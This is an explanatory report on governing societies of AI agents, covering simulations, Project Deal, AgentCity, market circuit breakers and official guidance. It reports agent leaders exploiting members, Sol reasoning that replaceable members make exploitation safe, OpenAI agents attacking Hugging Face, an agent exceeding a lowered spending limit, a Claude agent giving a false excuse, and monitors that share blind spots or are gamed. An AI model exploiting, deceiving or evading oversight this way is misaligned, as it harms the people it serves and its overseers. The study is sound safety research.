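If the leader is honest, members are always better off in a larger group, but the leader has less reason to be honest as the group grows. Only groups of three to seven agents are both worth joining and able to discipline their leader. Thirty agents would therefore have to split into between five and ten groups. A single leader for all thirty would save the most money, but one member's threat to leave would hardly matter to that leader.

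The upper limit is sensitive to the rules. It would rise from 7 to 16 if members could leave after every round, and fall to 3 if they were locked in for 20 rounds. It would also fall to 5 if only half of the exploited members noticed and left, and to 4 if only a quarter did. The leader can't get round the limit by exploiting several members at once, because each further departure harms the leader more than the last.

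With real agents, the operator usually decides whether to leave a platform, and it may have spent months building a reputation and a customer list there. If the operator can't take these elsewhere, the effect is similar to a longer lock-in. A rule letting operators move an agent's record to another platform might therefore restrain leaders more than adding another platform would.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present the limits as conditions under which accountable groups can exist, but don't predict that agents will form such groups. Larger groups can survive, and checks other than individual departures, such as audits, legal penalties or members leaving together, might keep their leaders honest.

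### Thirty agents choose their leaders

To see what agents would do, the researchers ran ten simulations with the numbers from the worked case. Each had 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and lasted 20 epochs of five rounds. Five simulations began with one randomly chosen leader in charge of everyone. In the other five, all the agents began alone and could volunteer to lead.

Between epochs, exploited members had to leave their leaders. Other agents could stay, leave or volunteer to lead a new group. An agent that left could not rejoin the same leader immediately, but before each later choice of group there was a 50% chance that it would be allowed to. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own payoff and used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. The simulations therefore test self-interested agents and provide little evidence of how the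 same model would lead if asked to be fair.

The researchers counted an epoch as polycentric if it had at least two groups of three to seven agents. Of the 200 epochs, 117 qualified, and every simulation had some of these. But the groups kept changing. Agents joined larger groups to save money, leaders exploited them, and the exploited agents left and formed new groups. One simulation stayed polycentric for ten epochs in a row. Some groups grew to 14 agents, twice the limit of seven.

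| | Began with one leader | Began with everyone alone |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Time agents spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Time members spent being exploited, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Members' share of the gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

The count of 117 is based on a lenient test for polycentric governance. An epoch qualifies if it has two groups of the right size, even if most agents are somewhere else, whereas the theory requires five to ten groups that include everyone. Agents spent about three-quarters of their time outside the target range. Epochs also qualify regardless of whether the leaders of those groups were honest.

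The gains are measured against the cost of working alone. In four of the five simulations that began with one leader, members as a whole ended up worse off than if they had never joined a group. An exploited member loses 0.6 in control and 0.4 to the leader, which together equal the full cost of working alone, and it still has to bear its share of the group's cost.

Exploitation explains only part of the leaders' share. Because leaders keep control of their own decisions, even an honest leader of seven agents would receive about 36% of the gains, and an honest leader of three would receive 83%. To share the benefits more evenly, leaders would therefore have to pay members as well as be honest.

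A decentralised start seems to have helped members somewhat, and their share of the gains was positive in all five simulations that began that way. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only five pairs of simulations. Leaders took most of the gains whether or not the simulation started decentralised.

### The larger model exploits more often

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model, the same decisions that Luna had faced, with the same history and options. Sol couldn't see Luna's answers, and its own answers did not change the simulation. The two models were almost equally keen to lead. Luna volunteered in 96.5% of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.2%. They differed more in what they did as leaders, over 1,988 decisions:

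| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Began exploiting at least one more member | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| The same, in groups of three to seven | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| The same, in groups of more than seven | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| Share of available members chosen, when it did exploit | 81.6% | 74.3% |

Both models exploited less in groups of three to seven than in larger ones, as the theory suggests, but still exploited fairly often. Luna's overall rate is higher than its rate in either range of sizes, so it must have exploited most often in groups of two. The simple model predicts the opposite, since a leader with one member has the most to lose. A likely reason for Luna's result is that a lone member is better off leaving anyway, so the leader has little to lose by exploiting them.

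The models' written explanations suggest why Sol sometimes exploited when Luna did not. In the 440 cases where only Sol exploited, Luna mostly wrote that its costs would rise after members left, while Sol mostly wrote that other agents would replace them. These explanations may not be what caused the decisions, but Sol had identified a weakness in the theory, which is that members who leave can be replaced.

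### When leavers are easy to replace

The seven-agent limit assumes that nobody ever replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations new members could join at the next opportunity and old ones could eventually return. If a leader fills the gap after one epoch, the departure hurts it for only five rounds instead of the rest of the game. In a group of seven, the leader's expected loss then falls from 2.26 to 0.11, while its gain from exploitation stays at 1.96. Only a group of two could then restrain its leader, and two agents are too few to make joining worthwhile. Real agent societies may be closer to this case, because operators can quickly launch new agents or copy existing ones.

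Leaders would find it harder to replace members who left if newcomers knew how those leaders had treated their groups. In the simulations, agents could see the size of every group but learned about exploitation only when they were its victims. A leader that had exploited half its group could therefore recruit agents with no bad experience of it. This fails one of the conditions that Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues set for useful competition, that people can compare performance. Publishing each leader's record might make leaving a stronger threat, but the experiment did not test this.

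Members must also notice that something is wrong. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long marketplace in which Anthropic had Claude agents trade items for 69 employees. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet the two groups rated their deals as almost equally fair.

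They could see their own deal but not the one they might have had. In the Delegation Dilemma, every victim knows that it is a victim, so leaving was more likely to work in the simulations than it would be in a market like this. If members never notice that they are victims, *α* is zero, and the threat of leaving can't discipline any leader.

### Several centres that think alike

Another objection is that formally separate centres may all run on the same model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity (how authority is divided) from behavioural diversity (whether different centres make different decisions in the same situation). Trial and error depends on behavioural diversity. If the rule-makers on ten platforms all propose the same quota, only one policy has been tried, and if the quota is wrong, members can't escape it by switching platforms.

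Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming-game experiments with agents, cites the Flash Crash of May 2010 as a warning. A large automated sale interacted with high-speed trading programs, and American stock markets plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. He argues that a market with millions of participants can behave like one with a handful if they all reason in similar ways. He and Mukhopadhyay's team both cite *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study that found that different language models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. The study did not test decisions about governance, so it makes the worry plausible but doesn't show how large the problem is.

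Luna and Sol made the same choice about whether to exploit in 65.7% of cases, compared with about 53% expected if they had chosen independently at the same overall rates. They still disagreed fairly often, which offers some reassurance given that both came from OpenAI. But the comparison can't show whether two Luna leaders make the same mistakes at the same time, which is the more worrying case for a society that runs on one popular model. Using different models also doesn't guarantee better conduct, since replacing some Luna leaders with Sol would probably have increased exploitation.

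How much similarity between the centres matters depends on the job. If several centres use the same simple program to refuse arson, they will agree, as they should. Similarity is a greater problem when they have to judge whether a message is a threat or whether a set of prices shows collusion, because every centre may accept the same bad argument.

### Nobody between the platforms

Baronchelli thinks several centres will probably emerge, but not in the form the polycentric theorists wanted. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Each platform would be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense, able to keep order among its own agents, but relations between platforms would resemble the state of nature that Hobbes wanted to end.

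Suppose an agent on one platform sells faulty data to an agent on another. The seller's platform has the seller's log, but it also has a reason to favour the seller, which is its customer. The buyer's platform can ban the seller but can't make it pay the money back. If both platforms claim their own records are correct, someone outside them has to decide.

The same gap appears when a harm has no single culprit. Baronchelli borrows Hobbes's distinction between an actor and an author. An agent that makes a deal is the actor, and the person who authorised the agent is the author, who is bound by the deal. But thousands of authorised deals can together produce a going price or a standard contract term that nobody authorised. A person harmed by that price or term may have nobody to complain to, because nothing was wrong with any individual deal. Baronchelli judges any arrangement by whether such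 a person can reach someone with the authority to put the outcome right.

He bases his forecast about platforms on how markets have developed, and he offers no data on disputes between agent platforms. Ordinary courts can already hear some of these disputes, as they did for California's water suppliers. The forecast doesn't refute the original theory, which included a way to resolve conflicts from the start, but it is a reason not to assume that a market with several platforms has a way to resolve them.

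Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among different institutions, as in financial markets, so that each does a different job in governing the same members. With several rival platforms, by contrast, each platform does all the governing of its own members.

### Agents legislate, software executes, humans judge

AgentCity is the most detailed plan for dividing the jobs this way. Agents would write the working rules, ordinary software would carry them out, and humans would decide disputes and punish the agents' owners. Ruan and Zhang want the rules written as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the contracts, even if nobody can follow the reasoning of the agents that wrote them.

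The contracts have three tiers. Humans write the top tier, which sets the society's purpose and its absolute limits. For now, they also write the middle tier, which sets the procedures for making laws, doing work and judging disputes. Agents write only the lowest tier, which covers matters such as a task's budget, deadline and quality standard. In Elinor Ostrom's terms, agents control many of the operational rules but not the collective-choice or constitutional ones. They can't change how the system calculates their reputations, for example.

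A proposal needs five sponsors. After up to three rounds of discussion, at least 60% of the agents must vote, and each ranks all the options. A program then checks the winning option against the constitution and blocks it if it is unconstitutional. Every agent is linked to a human owner, who puts down a deposit. A panel of at least five people can freeze an agent or confiscate part of the owner's deposit, and two-thirds of the panel can penalise one of its own members.

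This would make it hard for a host to delete crimes from the log, and owners who joined could take their disputes to the same panel. But it works by putting everyone under one constitution, whose mandate comes from the humans who provide the money. Because it separates powers only within a single system, there would still be no one to judge a dispute with a rival system.

Ruan and Zhang acknowledge other gaps. They assume that the agents that run debates and turn votes into contracts are trustworthy. They also accept that if the human judges are corrupt and most agents are hostile, nothing in the design would stop them, because the software would execute bad laws.

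Their central claim is more doubtful. They argue that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole society will come to serve human intentions without rules imposed from above. But loyal agents will still clash when their owners' interests conflict, as the restaurant-booking assistants would. The agents' laws would have to resolve such conflicts, so the plan needs to show that agents can write good enough laws.

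The proposed experiment would be a reasonable way to find out. It compares four versions of an economy with 200 agents, from one without rules to the full design, in 40 runs. About 15% of the agents are adversarial, and halfway through, 15 more adversarial agents arrive while 20 of the most reputable leave. Ruan and Zhang predict that the full design will complete at least eight of ten projects and that the version without rules will complete fewer than four. They fixed these predictions in advance and stated what would count against them, but their plan lists the main model as still to be selected, so AgentCity is not yet evidence that separated powers work. The experiment would also simulate the human judges with fixed decision rules, so even a good result would not show how real people would handle the cases.

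### AI systems that check one another

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, propose a looser division of powers in which AI systems also do some of the judging. They think correcting one model at a time can't scale to billions of agents, and call for "institutional alignment", in which lasting roles and norms guide agents' behaviour. Their example is a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, no matter who fills them.

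They want governments to have AI systems built around values such as transparency, equity and due process, to check the systems of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. A court's AI might examine whether risk assessments by an executive agency's AI meet constitutional standards. Companies' systems would check the government's in return, and humans would keep roles throughout.

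This deals with a problem that AgentCity leaves largely to its human panel, which is that people may be too slow to examine the conduct of thousands of agents. Evans and his co-authors doubt that a financial regulator using spreadsheets could detect collusion among AI trading systems. But an AI auditor needs access to the other side's records and some power to act on what it finds, and they don't say who would grant either.

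The essay does not test its governance proposal. Its main evidence concerns reasoning inside single models. Evans and colleagues report that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view while working on a hard problem, and that encouraging this improves their accuracy. Disagreement may well help a model find the right answer when all sides of the debate serve the same goal, but a company under audit has a reason to hide the answer. The rebuilt town came closer to that situation. However, its organisations checked one another with fixed programs that only had to recognise a forbidden action, whereas an AI auditor would have to judge whether a hiring decision was fair.

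## What human authority adds and where it runs out

Someone has to choose the standard of fairness that an AI auditor uses to judge hiring decisions. Törnberg would leave such choices to people, and so would Ruan and Zhang in AgentCity, but both plans let agents decide many other things.

### Why people should set the purposes

A group can cooperate well towards a bad end. Törnberg separates collective capability (what a population of agents can accomplish) from collective alignment (whether its activities keep to the objectives and limits people have set). OpenAI's agents showed a lot of capability but very little alignment in July 2026, and better cooperation would only have made their attack on Hugging Face more effective. Rules that help agents share work or keep promises therefore can't replace a decision about what the work is for.

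Törnberg wants researchers to measure capability and alignment separately. They can test capability with tasks that have checkable answers, and alignment by seeing whether a population of agents resists unauthorised coordination. Such experiments can show whether agents keep to an objective, but not whether anyone had the right to set it.

That is a question of legitimacy. A common answer in political theory is that the people a decision affects should have a say in it, either directly or through someone they can remove from office. Sending an agent to negotiate doesn't guarantee this. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes offices and homes where agents for landlords, tenants and electricity networks bargain over heating and cooling. Many tenants will have an agent that somebody else chose, and they will have to live or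 work in the temperatures it negotiates.

Someone must also answer for what goes wrong, which means explaining it, putting it right and paying for the damage. An agent can do some of the explaining but has no money of its own. It may also be hard to tell who is at fault. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists seven possible causes of a harmful act, including a flaw in the model, a malicious request from a user, a hack by another agent and misalignment that arises only when agents interact. The paper suggests treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company.

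The suggestion builds on a theory that the philosopher Christian List helped develop and discusses in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026). The theory holds that firms and states are goal-directed agents in their own right. But a firm has assets and directors, and a group of AI agents has neither unless people provide them. Ghoroghi therefore asks who would fund compensation. It could be the owner of the building, the companies that supplied the agents, or a pool that charges every agent according to its use.

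### Purposes for people, means for agents

Törnberg would have people set the purposes and limits and let agents choose the means. In science, for example, a public body might pick a research goal and set money aside for it. Agents would develop competing hypotheses, and the body would use the money to reward independently confirmed progress. Agents might then pursue whatever counts as progress and miss discoveries nobody had asked for, so Törnberg would also leave room for open-ended exploration.

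This division is one of seven principles that Törnberg draws from research on human institutions and applies to science done by AI agents:

| Principle | In science done by agents | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they all use | Operators review papers to earn the right to submit their own | Careless reviews and traded favours |
| Those with authority answer for it | Agents become editors on their record, and authors can appeal | Established editors accumulate power |
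| Different jobs stay separate | One decision covers whether a finding is sound, another how much attention it deserves | The two decisions become hard to coordinate |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and model families | Agents that look independent share the same errors |
| Criticism leads to correction | Replications earn rewards, and findings stay open to revision | Tactical challenges and noise |
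| People set purposes, agents choose means | Public goals, with freedom of method | Narrow pursuit of whatever earns rewards |
| Institutions learn | Researchers compare similar populations under different rules | Rules that work alone fail in combination |

In practice, purposes and means are hard to separate. OpenAI's agents broke into another company as a means to their goal, so people have to foresee which means to forbid. A choice of means can also settle questions that the goal left open. For example, agents told to cut a building's energy use may end up deciding how hot the top floor can get.

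Törnberg is fairly specific about how an agent working as an editor would answer for its decisions, through records and independent appeals, but much less specific about how the people who set the purposes would answer to those affected.

### Sixty-nine employees and their agents

Authority over an agent does little for someone who can't tell how well it has served them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in an office market where Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should bargain. After that nobody could intervene, and the agents, with $100 each to spend, closed deals without asking their owners.

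Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one run, in which every agent used Opus, was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods. Nobody therefore lost money by having the weaker agent, but the simulated runs show how much they would have lost.

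| | People with Opus, compared with people with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, out of 7 | 0.22 higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, compared with 4.06 |

The median price was $12, so each price gap was worth about a fifth of a typical item.

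Baronchelli says the fairness ratings were equal because people didn't see the deal they might have got, but the survey showed participants the results of all four runs and asked them to rank them. Participants didn't know which model had represented them in each run. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

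Some of those 11 may not have been mistaken, because people got different sets of goods in different runs, and a person might reasonably prefer something they wanted to a few extra dollars. The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret, because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so opposite complaints could cancel out in the average. The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, and only 52 of them finished the survey.

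The employees controlled their agents mainly through instructions, which also had little effect. Some told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to colleagues. Hard bargainers' items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from higher asking prices, and hard-bargaining buyers paid no less. The choice of model, in which the employees had no part, mattered more.

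To make such markets fairer, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. In Project Deal, every agent had $100 and the stronger ones still got better prices, which suggests that equal budgets aren't enough. Tomašev and colleagues accept that capable agents may bid better. Dworkin's test is also weak here, because people who don't notice that they did worse have no reason to prefer another person's share.

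### More than anyone can read

In the real run, each employee took part in about five deals. A platform or regulator would have far more to check. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in five days, and one person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours to check them.

Tomašev and colleagues think people will often be unable to oversee agents in real time, so they propose oversight in tiers. Automated overseers would watch every transaction, enforce the basic rules and flag anything odd. A second automated layer could freeze an account or a payment while it gathered the records. Human experts would see only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

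Suppose a market handles ten million transactions a day, the first layer flags one in a thousand, and the second passes one in a hundred of those to people. A small team could manage the resulting 100 cases a day, but it would depend on machines for everything it knew about the other 9,999,900 transactions. If the automated overseers shared a blind spot with the agents they watched, the most important cases might never reach a person.

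Reviewers could also check some unflagged transactions at random. A daily sample of 100 would probably reveal a fault that affected one transaction in 50, but almost certainly not one that affected one in 100,000. Reviewers therefore depend on the first layer to flag rare faults, and whoever adjusts that layer can quietly influence their decisions, much as whoever sets a ballot can influence voters.

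The people with that power also have interests of their own. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that large digital platforms now define how markets operate as well as taking part in them. He expects them to become "the de facto sovereigns of the 21st century" unless governments regulate them or break them up. A platform that takes a commission on every sale earns more when prices rise, so it has little reason to look hard for collusion among selling agents. Human control of such a market would mean control by the platform's operators rather than by its buyers.

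Human controls can also fail to take effect when they are needed. In May 2010, American stock markets had circuit breakers to halt trading, but the Flash Crash did not trigger them.

### An emergency brake for share prices

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, market-wide breakers had existed since October 1988. The old SEC rules halted trading only after the Dow Jones index had fallen 10% in a day, and in 2010 the index recovered before reaching that point.

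A smaller trading halt did take effect in the E-Mini, a futures contract tied to the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that one fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices steadied, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

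Five seconds is too short for people to work out what is going wrong. The pause may have helped by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another, but we can't tell from a single episode whether it caused the recovery.

Regulators and exchanges then tried breakers for individual shares. In April 2011, according to the SEC, the exchanges proposed replacing these with price bands. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that the bands stop a share from trading more than a set percentage above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. With a band of 5% and an average price of $100, the share can't trade below $95 or above $105.

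In May 2012 the SEC approved new rules that halt trading across the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. If the index had closed at 5,000, the first halt would come at 4,650.

People chose the purpose of these rules, an orderly market, and set the percentages. Software monitors the market and enforces the rules because people couldn't do either fast enough. People also revise the rules when they work badly. In August 2015, another sudden crash hurt exchange-traded funds, which people buy and sell like shares. Pollackov (2017), in *SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules*, blames the damage partly on the breakdown of mechanisms meant to prevent volatility. The SEC changed several of these mechanisms within a year.

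In March 2020 the circuit breakers halted the whole market four times, and the SEC asked for a study. The exchanges and other self-regulating bodies wrote the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), with advisers from firms such as the asset manager BlackRock. The industry therefore helped assess the breakers that govern its own trading, but the SEC made the decision. Its March 2022 order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, made the rules permanent after a years-long trial.

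Many agent populations would be harder to halt than a stock market. Exchanges can decide when to halt trading by looking at a share price, a single number that all sides accept, and a five-minute halt seldom does much harm. No such number shows when a population of research agents is in trouble, and stopping agents halfway through a task may create new problems.

### A ceiling of 28 degrees

Ghoroghi's plan for buildings has both a number to check and a safe fallback. It also adds a constitution that binds every agent, whoever built it. The constitution's rules are harder to change than ordinary ones, and a verifier enforces them. The verifier is a program, separate from the agents, with a simplified physical model of the building. It blocks any command that breaks the rules before the command reaches equipment such as the chillers.

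Ghoroghi gives the example of an office on a summer afternoon. At 13:20, an agent for the electricity grid offers to pay the building to use 120 kilowatts less between 14:00 and 16:00, and the contract allows 60 seconds to reply. The building operator's agent aims to let the rooms warm up, but two rules limit how far. An ordinary rule caps the temperature at 26°C, but the tenants' agent may raise the cap to 27°C in return for compensation, and does so. An entrenched rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28°C to protect occupants who have no part in the bargain, including those especially vulnerable to heat.

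The verifier's predictions can be wrong by about 1.2 degrees either way. It checks the ordinary rule against its central prediction, because the parties to the bargain can price that risk between them. It checks the entrenched rule against the hottest likely outcome. A plan with a predicted peak of *T* must therefore satisfy both

*T* ≤ 27 and *T* + 1.2 ≤ 28.

The second condition is stricter, and limits *T* to 26.8.

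| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the cooling water | 3 degrees warmer | 2 degrees warmer, after cooling the rooms in advance |
| Power saved | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Predicted peak | 27.5°C | 26.7°C |
| Hottest likely peak | 28.7°C | 27.9°C |
| Verifier's answer | Refused at 13:20:19 | Accepted at 13:20:47 |

No person takes part in those 47 seconds. After the refusal, the building stays on its normal schedule. Humans exercise authority through the ceiling, which nobody can change without advance notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval.

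To decide which rules deserve this protection, Ghoroghi adapts a test from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. It compares the worst harm that absent or future people might suffer if those present could change a rule among themselves with the worst harm from making the rule rigid and slow to change. If the first harm is greater, the rule belongs in the constitution.

The verifier needs governing too. Its wrong approvals are easier to detect than its wrong refusals, because thermometers will show that rooms got too hot, but nobody can measure what would have happened under a refused command. Ghoroghi would let agents' owners appeal to human judges, who could replay the refused plan on a more accurate model. Agents may also learn to aim just inside the limit, as in the revised plan, which stays a tenth of a degree within it. Anyone who can feed the verifier false temperatures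 can also bypass the constitution without changing its text.

Nobody has yet run this system in a building. Ghoroghi describes the 1.2-degree margin as illustrative and notes that real margins are often larger. With a 2-degree margin, the ceiling would limit predicted peaks to 26°C, the same as the ordinary rule before the tenants' agent relaxed it. Relaxing the rule would then have no effect, and the agents would have much less to trade.

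### The edge of the agent economy

Price bands and verifiers work because every trade or command has to pass through one place, but agents that deal with one another across the internet have no such place. Tomašev and colleagues call the markets in which these agents trade a "sandbox economy". Such an economy may arise by accident or by design, and it may be more or less permeable, meaning that it and the human economy can affect each other more or less.

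Deals in three of Project Deal's four markets had almost no effect outside those markets. If an agent sold a broken bicycle too cheaply in one of them, no bicycle changed hands. Deals in the fourth had real effects because the owners had to honour them.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate action, a vast and permeable agent economy will emerge by accident, so that a crash among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. Sealing it off would make it useless, since agents could no longer buy or sell anything that people want. Someone therefore has to decide how open the boundary between the agent and human economies should be, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that no single actor can. Each company's choice affects the boundary, but a bank that made every agent wait for human approval before paying could lose customers to a bank that didn't.

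They suggest several ways to regain some control. Agents could trade in their own currency, which people could convert into ordinary money only at supervised points. Regulators could withdraw the credentials of agents that break the rules and perhaps make it illegal to deal with unregistered ones. Users might have to prove they are unique humans before claiming a share of a resource, so that no one could collect more by launching copies of an agent. Governments could first try all this in small, supervised markets, such as one that manages a university campus's energy.

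A special currency could also help people set purposes, because they could issue it as payment for work on a public goal. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that governments that choose such goals tend to favour particular industries and overlook side effects.

Supervised conversion would slow the spread of a financial crash, but other harms can cross the boundary without any currency being converted. For example, if selling agents agree on a high price, human buyers pay it in ordinary money. The SEC could approve the same price bands for every American exchange, so sellers could not escape to one without them. No regulator has that reach over agent markets, which can easily cross borders. The proposals come from seven researchers at Google DeepMind, which has its own stake in where the boundary is drawn.

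### Would agents have a claim to rule themselves?

The argument from legitimacy has so far been applied only to humans. If some AI agents had interests of their own, so that things could go well or badly for them, it would seem to cover them too. They would be more exposed to the rules than anyone, since a platform can suspend, alter or delete them. Excluding them just because they are software would look arbitrary. People might still govern them for a time, as guardians do for children, but guardians are supposed to act for the child's benefit, while operators run agents for their own.

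The usual reply is that nobody has shown that agents have such interests, though they may still have them. Pursuing a goal isn't enough, because on List's theory companies do that too, and few people think a company should have a vote. What agents say about themselves is also poor evidence. In Project Deal, one Claude agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, but only because its owner had told it to buy itself something. Another explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects it was playing the part of a human online.

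Even if agents had interests, people could take them into account without letting agents govern, just as the law protects animals and children, who have no vote. This comparison is less convincing for an agent that can understand a rule and argue about it as well as an adult can. But such an agent can also be one of a thousand copies, and if every agent had a vote, most of the votes would go to whoever could afford to run the most agents. A developer could also train its agents to want what the developer wants, and self-rule would then give the developer more power.

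A right to govern oneself also does not include a right to govern others. A town may set its own taxes but not those of the next town. Agents that sell goods, screen job applicants or control the heating constantly affect people, so those people would have a claim to a voice under the same principle that might give agents one. At most, agents could claim to decide alone on matters that affect only themselves, and few matters do while agents work for people.

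## Law and official guidance on populations of agents

Most official rules for AI apply to one system at a time and to the companies that build or run it. The text that covers interactions between agents in the most depth is *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which five researchers at Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's federal industry department in August 2026. It has no legal force, makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything, but it does set out who could prevent or repair each kind of failure.

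### Three tiers of shared rules

The Australian report sorts deployments into tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to send its agents, not on how capable the agents are.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Controls that remain | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Permissions, logs, tests of the whole system, shutdown | Little in principle, though staff can't review everything |
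| Federated: several organisations share an agreement | The participants together, or a company such as a marketplace owner | Each organisation's control of its own agents, plus shared identities, joint tests and dispute procedures | The power to inspect, stop or undo what other organisations' agents do |
| Open: no common authority | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary groups for their members | Limits on one's own agents, and distrust of all others | Anyone who can identify every agent or halt them all |

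In the first tier, one organisation does all five jobs of governance. In the second, each organisation still sets its own agents' purposes, but the agreement covers the common rules and much of the watching and enforcing between organisations. In the open tier, nobody does any of the five jobs for the population as a whole. The Australian report is mainly about watching and enforcing, and has little on who should choose the purposes.

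A group of agents can be unreliable even when an organisation fully controls it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Having one model check another therefore gives an organisation less protection than it might expect, even when the models are different.

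One of the easier remedies is to have agents fill in forms instead of writing to each other in prose. In the report's example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot's written request omits the departure city, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. On a form, the empty field would have stopped the booking until the chatbot asked the contractor for the city.

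The second tier needs compulsory controls, because some failures benefit the organisations best placed to stop them. Sellers profit when their agents collude, for example, so few will look hard for collusion unless the agreement requires it. The Australian report also recommends automatic brakes on the use of shared resources. American stock exchanges publish the trigger levels for their automatic brakes, but the report recommends keeping them secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Members can't easily plan around or contest limits they don't know.

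In the open tier, an organisation can give its agent very few powers, or it can let the agent deal widely and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The Australian report uses "polycentric governance" to mean the second option. This approach cannot bring in operators who gain by staying outside it, and the original theory relied on courts for such cases.

An organisation can also change tiers without noticing. A company may build a help desk for people, test it on people, and later find that many of its customers are agents it does not control.

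Much of the analysis of the upper tiers is about the future. Few of the companies the researchers consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents, and most agents that served the public had narrow tasks. But some of the infrastructure already exists. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them.

### Buying servers in each tier

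The report's example of an unauthorised purchase shows how the tiers differ. A company sends an agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace and lets it spend up to $20,000. Several days of negotiation follow, during which a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

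If the seller is another department of the same company, the purchase falls in the first tier. The company can cancel the order, move the money back, and find out from its own logs what went wrong. It can then make the agent recheck its authority before every commitment.

In the marketplace, the seller may already have shipped the servers. The buyer can't reverse the deal alone, so its practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could have prevented the problem by making both agents restate the terms before committing, or by holding every deal for a cooling-off period. Either measure slows trade, and the buyer can't impose it on the seller without the marketplace's help.

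In the open tier, the agent finds a seller through a public directory and compares its products using a tool that another agent may have written. Britain's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of one common type of agent tool in early 2025 and in 62% a year later. The agent then checks the seller's reputation score, which is worthless if the seller has registered many identities that praise one another (a Sybil attack). There is no marketplace to complain to, and the buyer can sue only after finding out who runs the seller.

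The buyer can still require human approval for large purchases, or have its bank refuse any payment above the current limit. Both controls work in every tier because neither depends on the seller. However, a bank limit blocks only the payment, so if the agent has already made a binding contract, the buyer could be in breach for not paying.

Finding the seller's owner may be the hardest part. When Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. This doesn't prove fraud, since some of those people may have run many agents, but it shows that a count of agents is a poor guide to the number of parties behind them. The technical standards for proving an agent's identity are mature, but there is no issuer of credentials that most people trust. Websites had a similar problem with encryption until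 Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically.

### Singapore's framework

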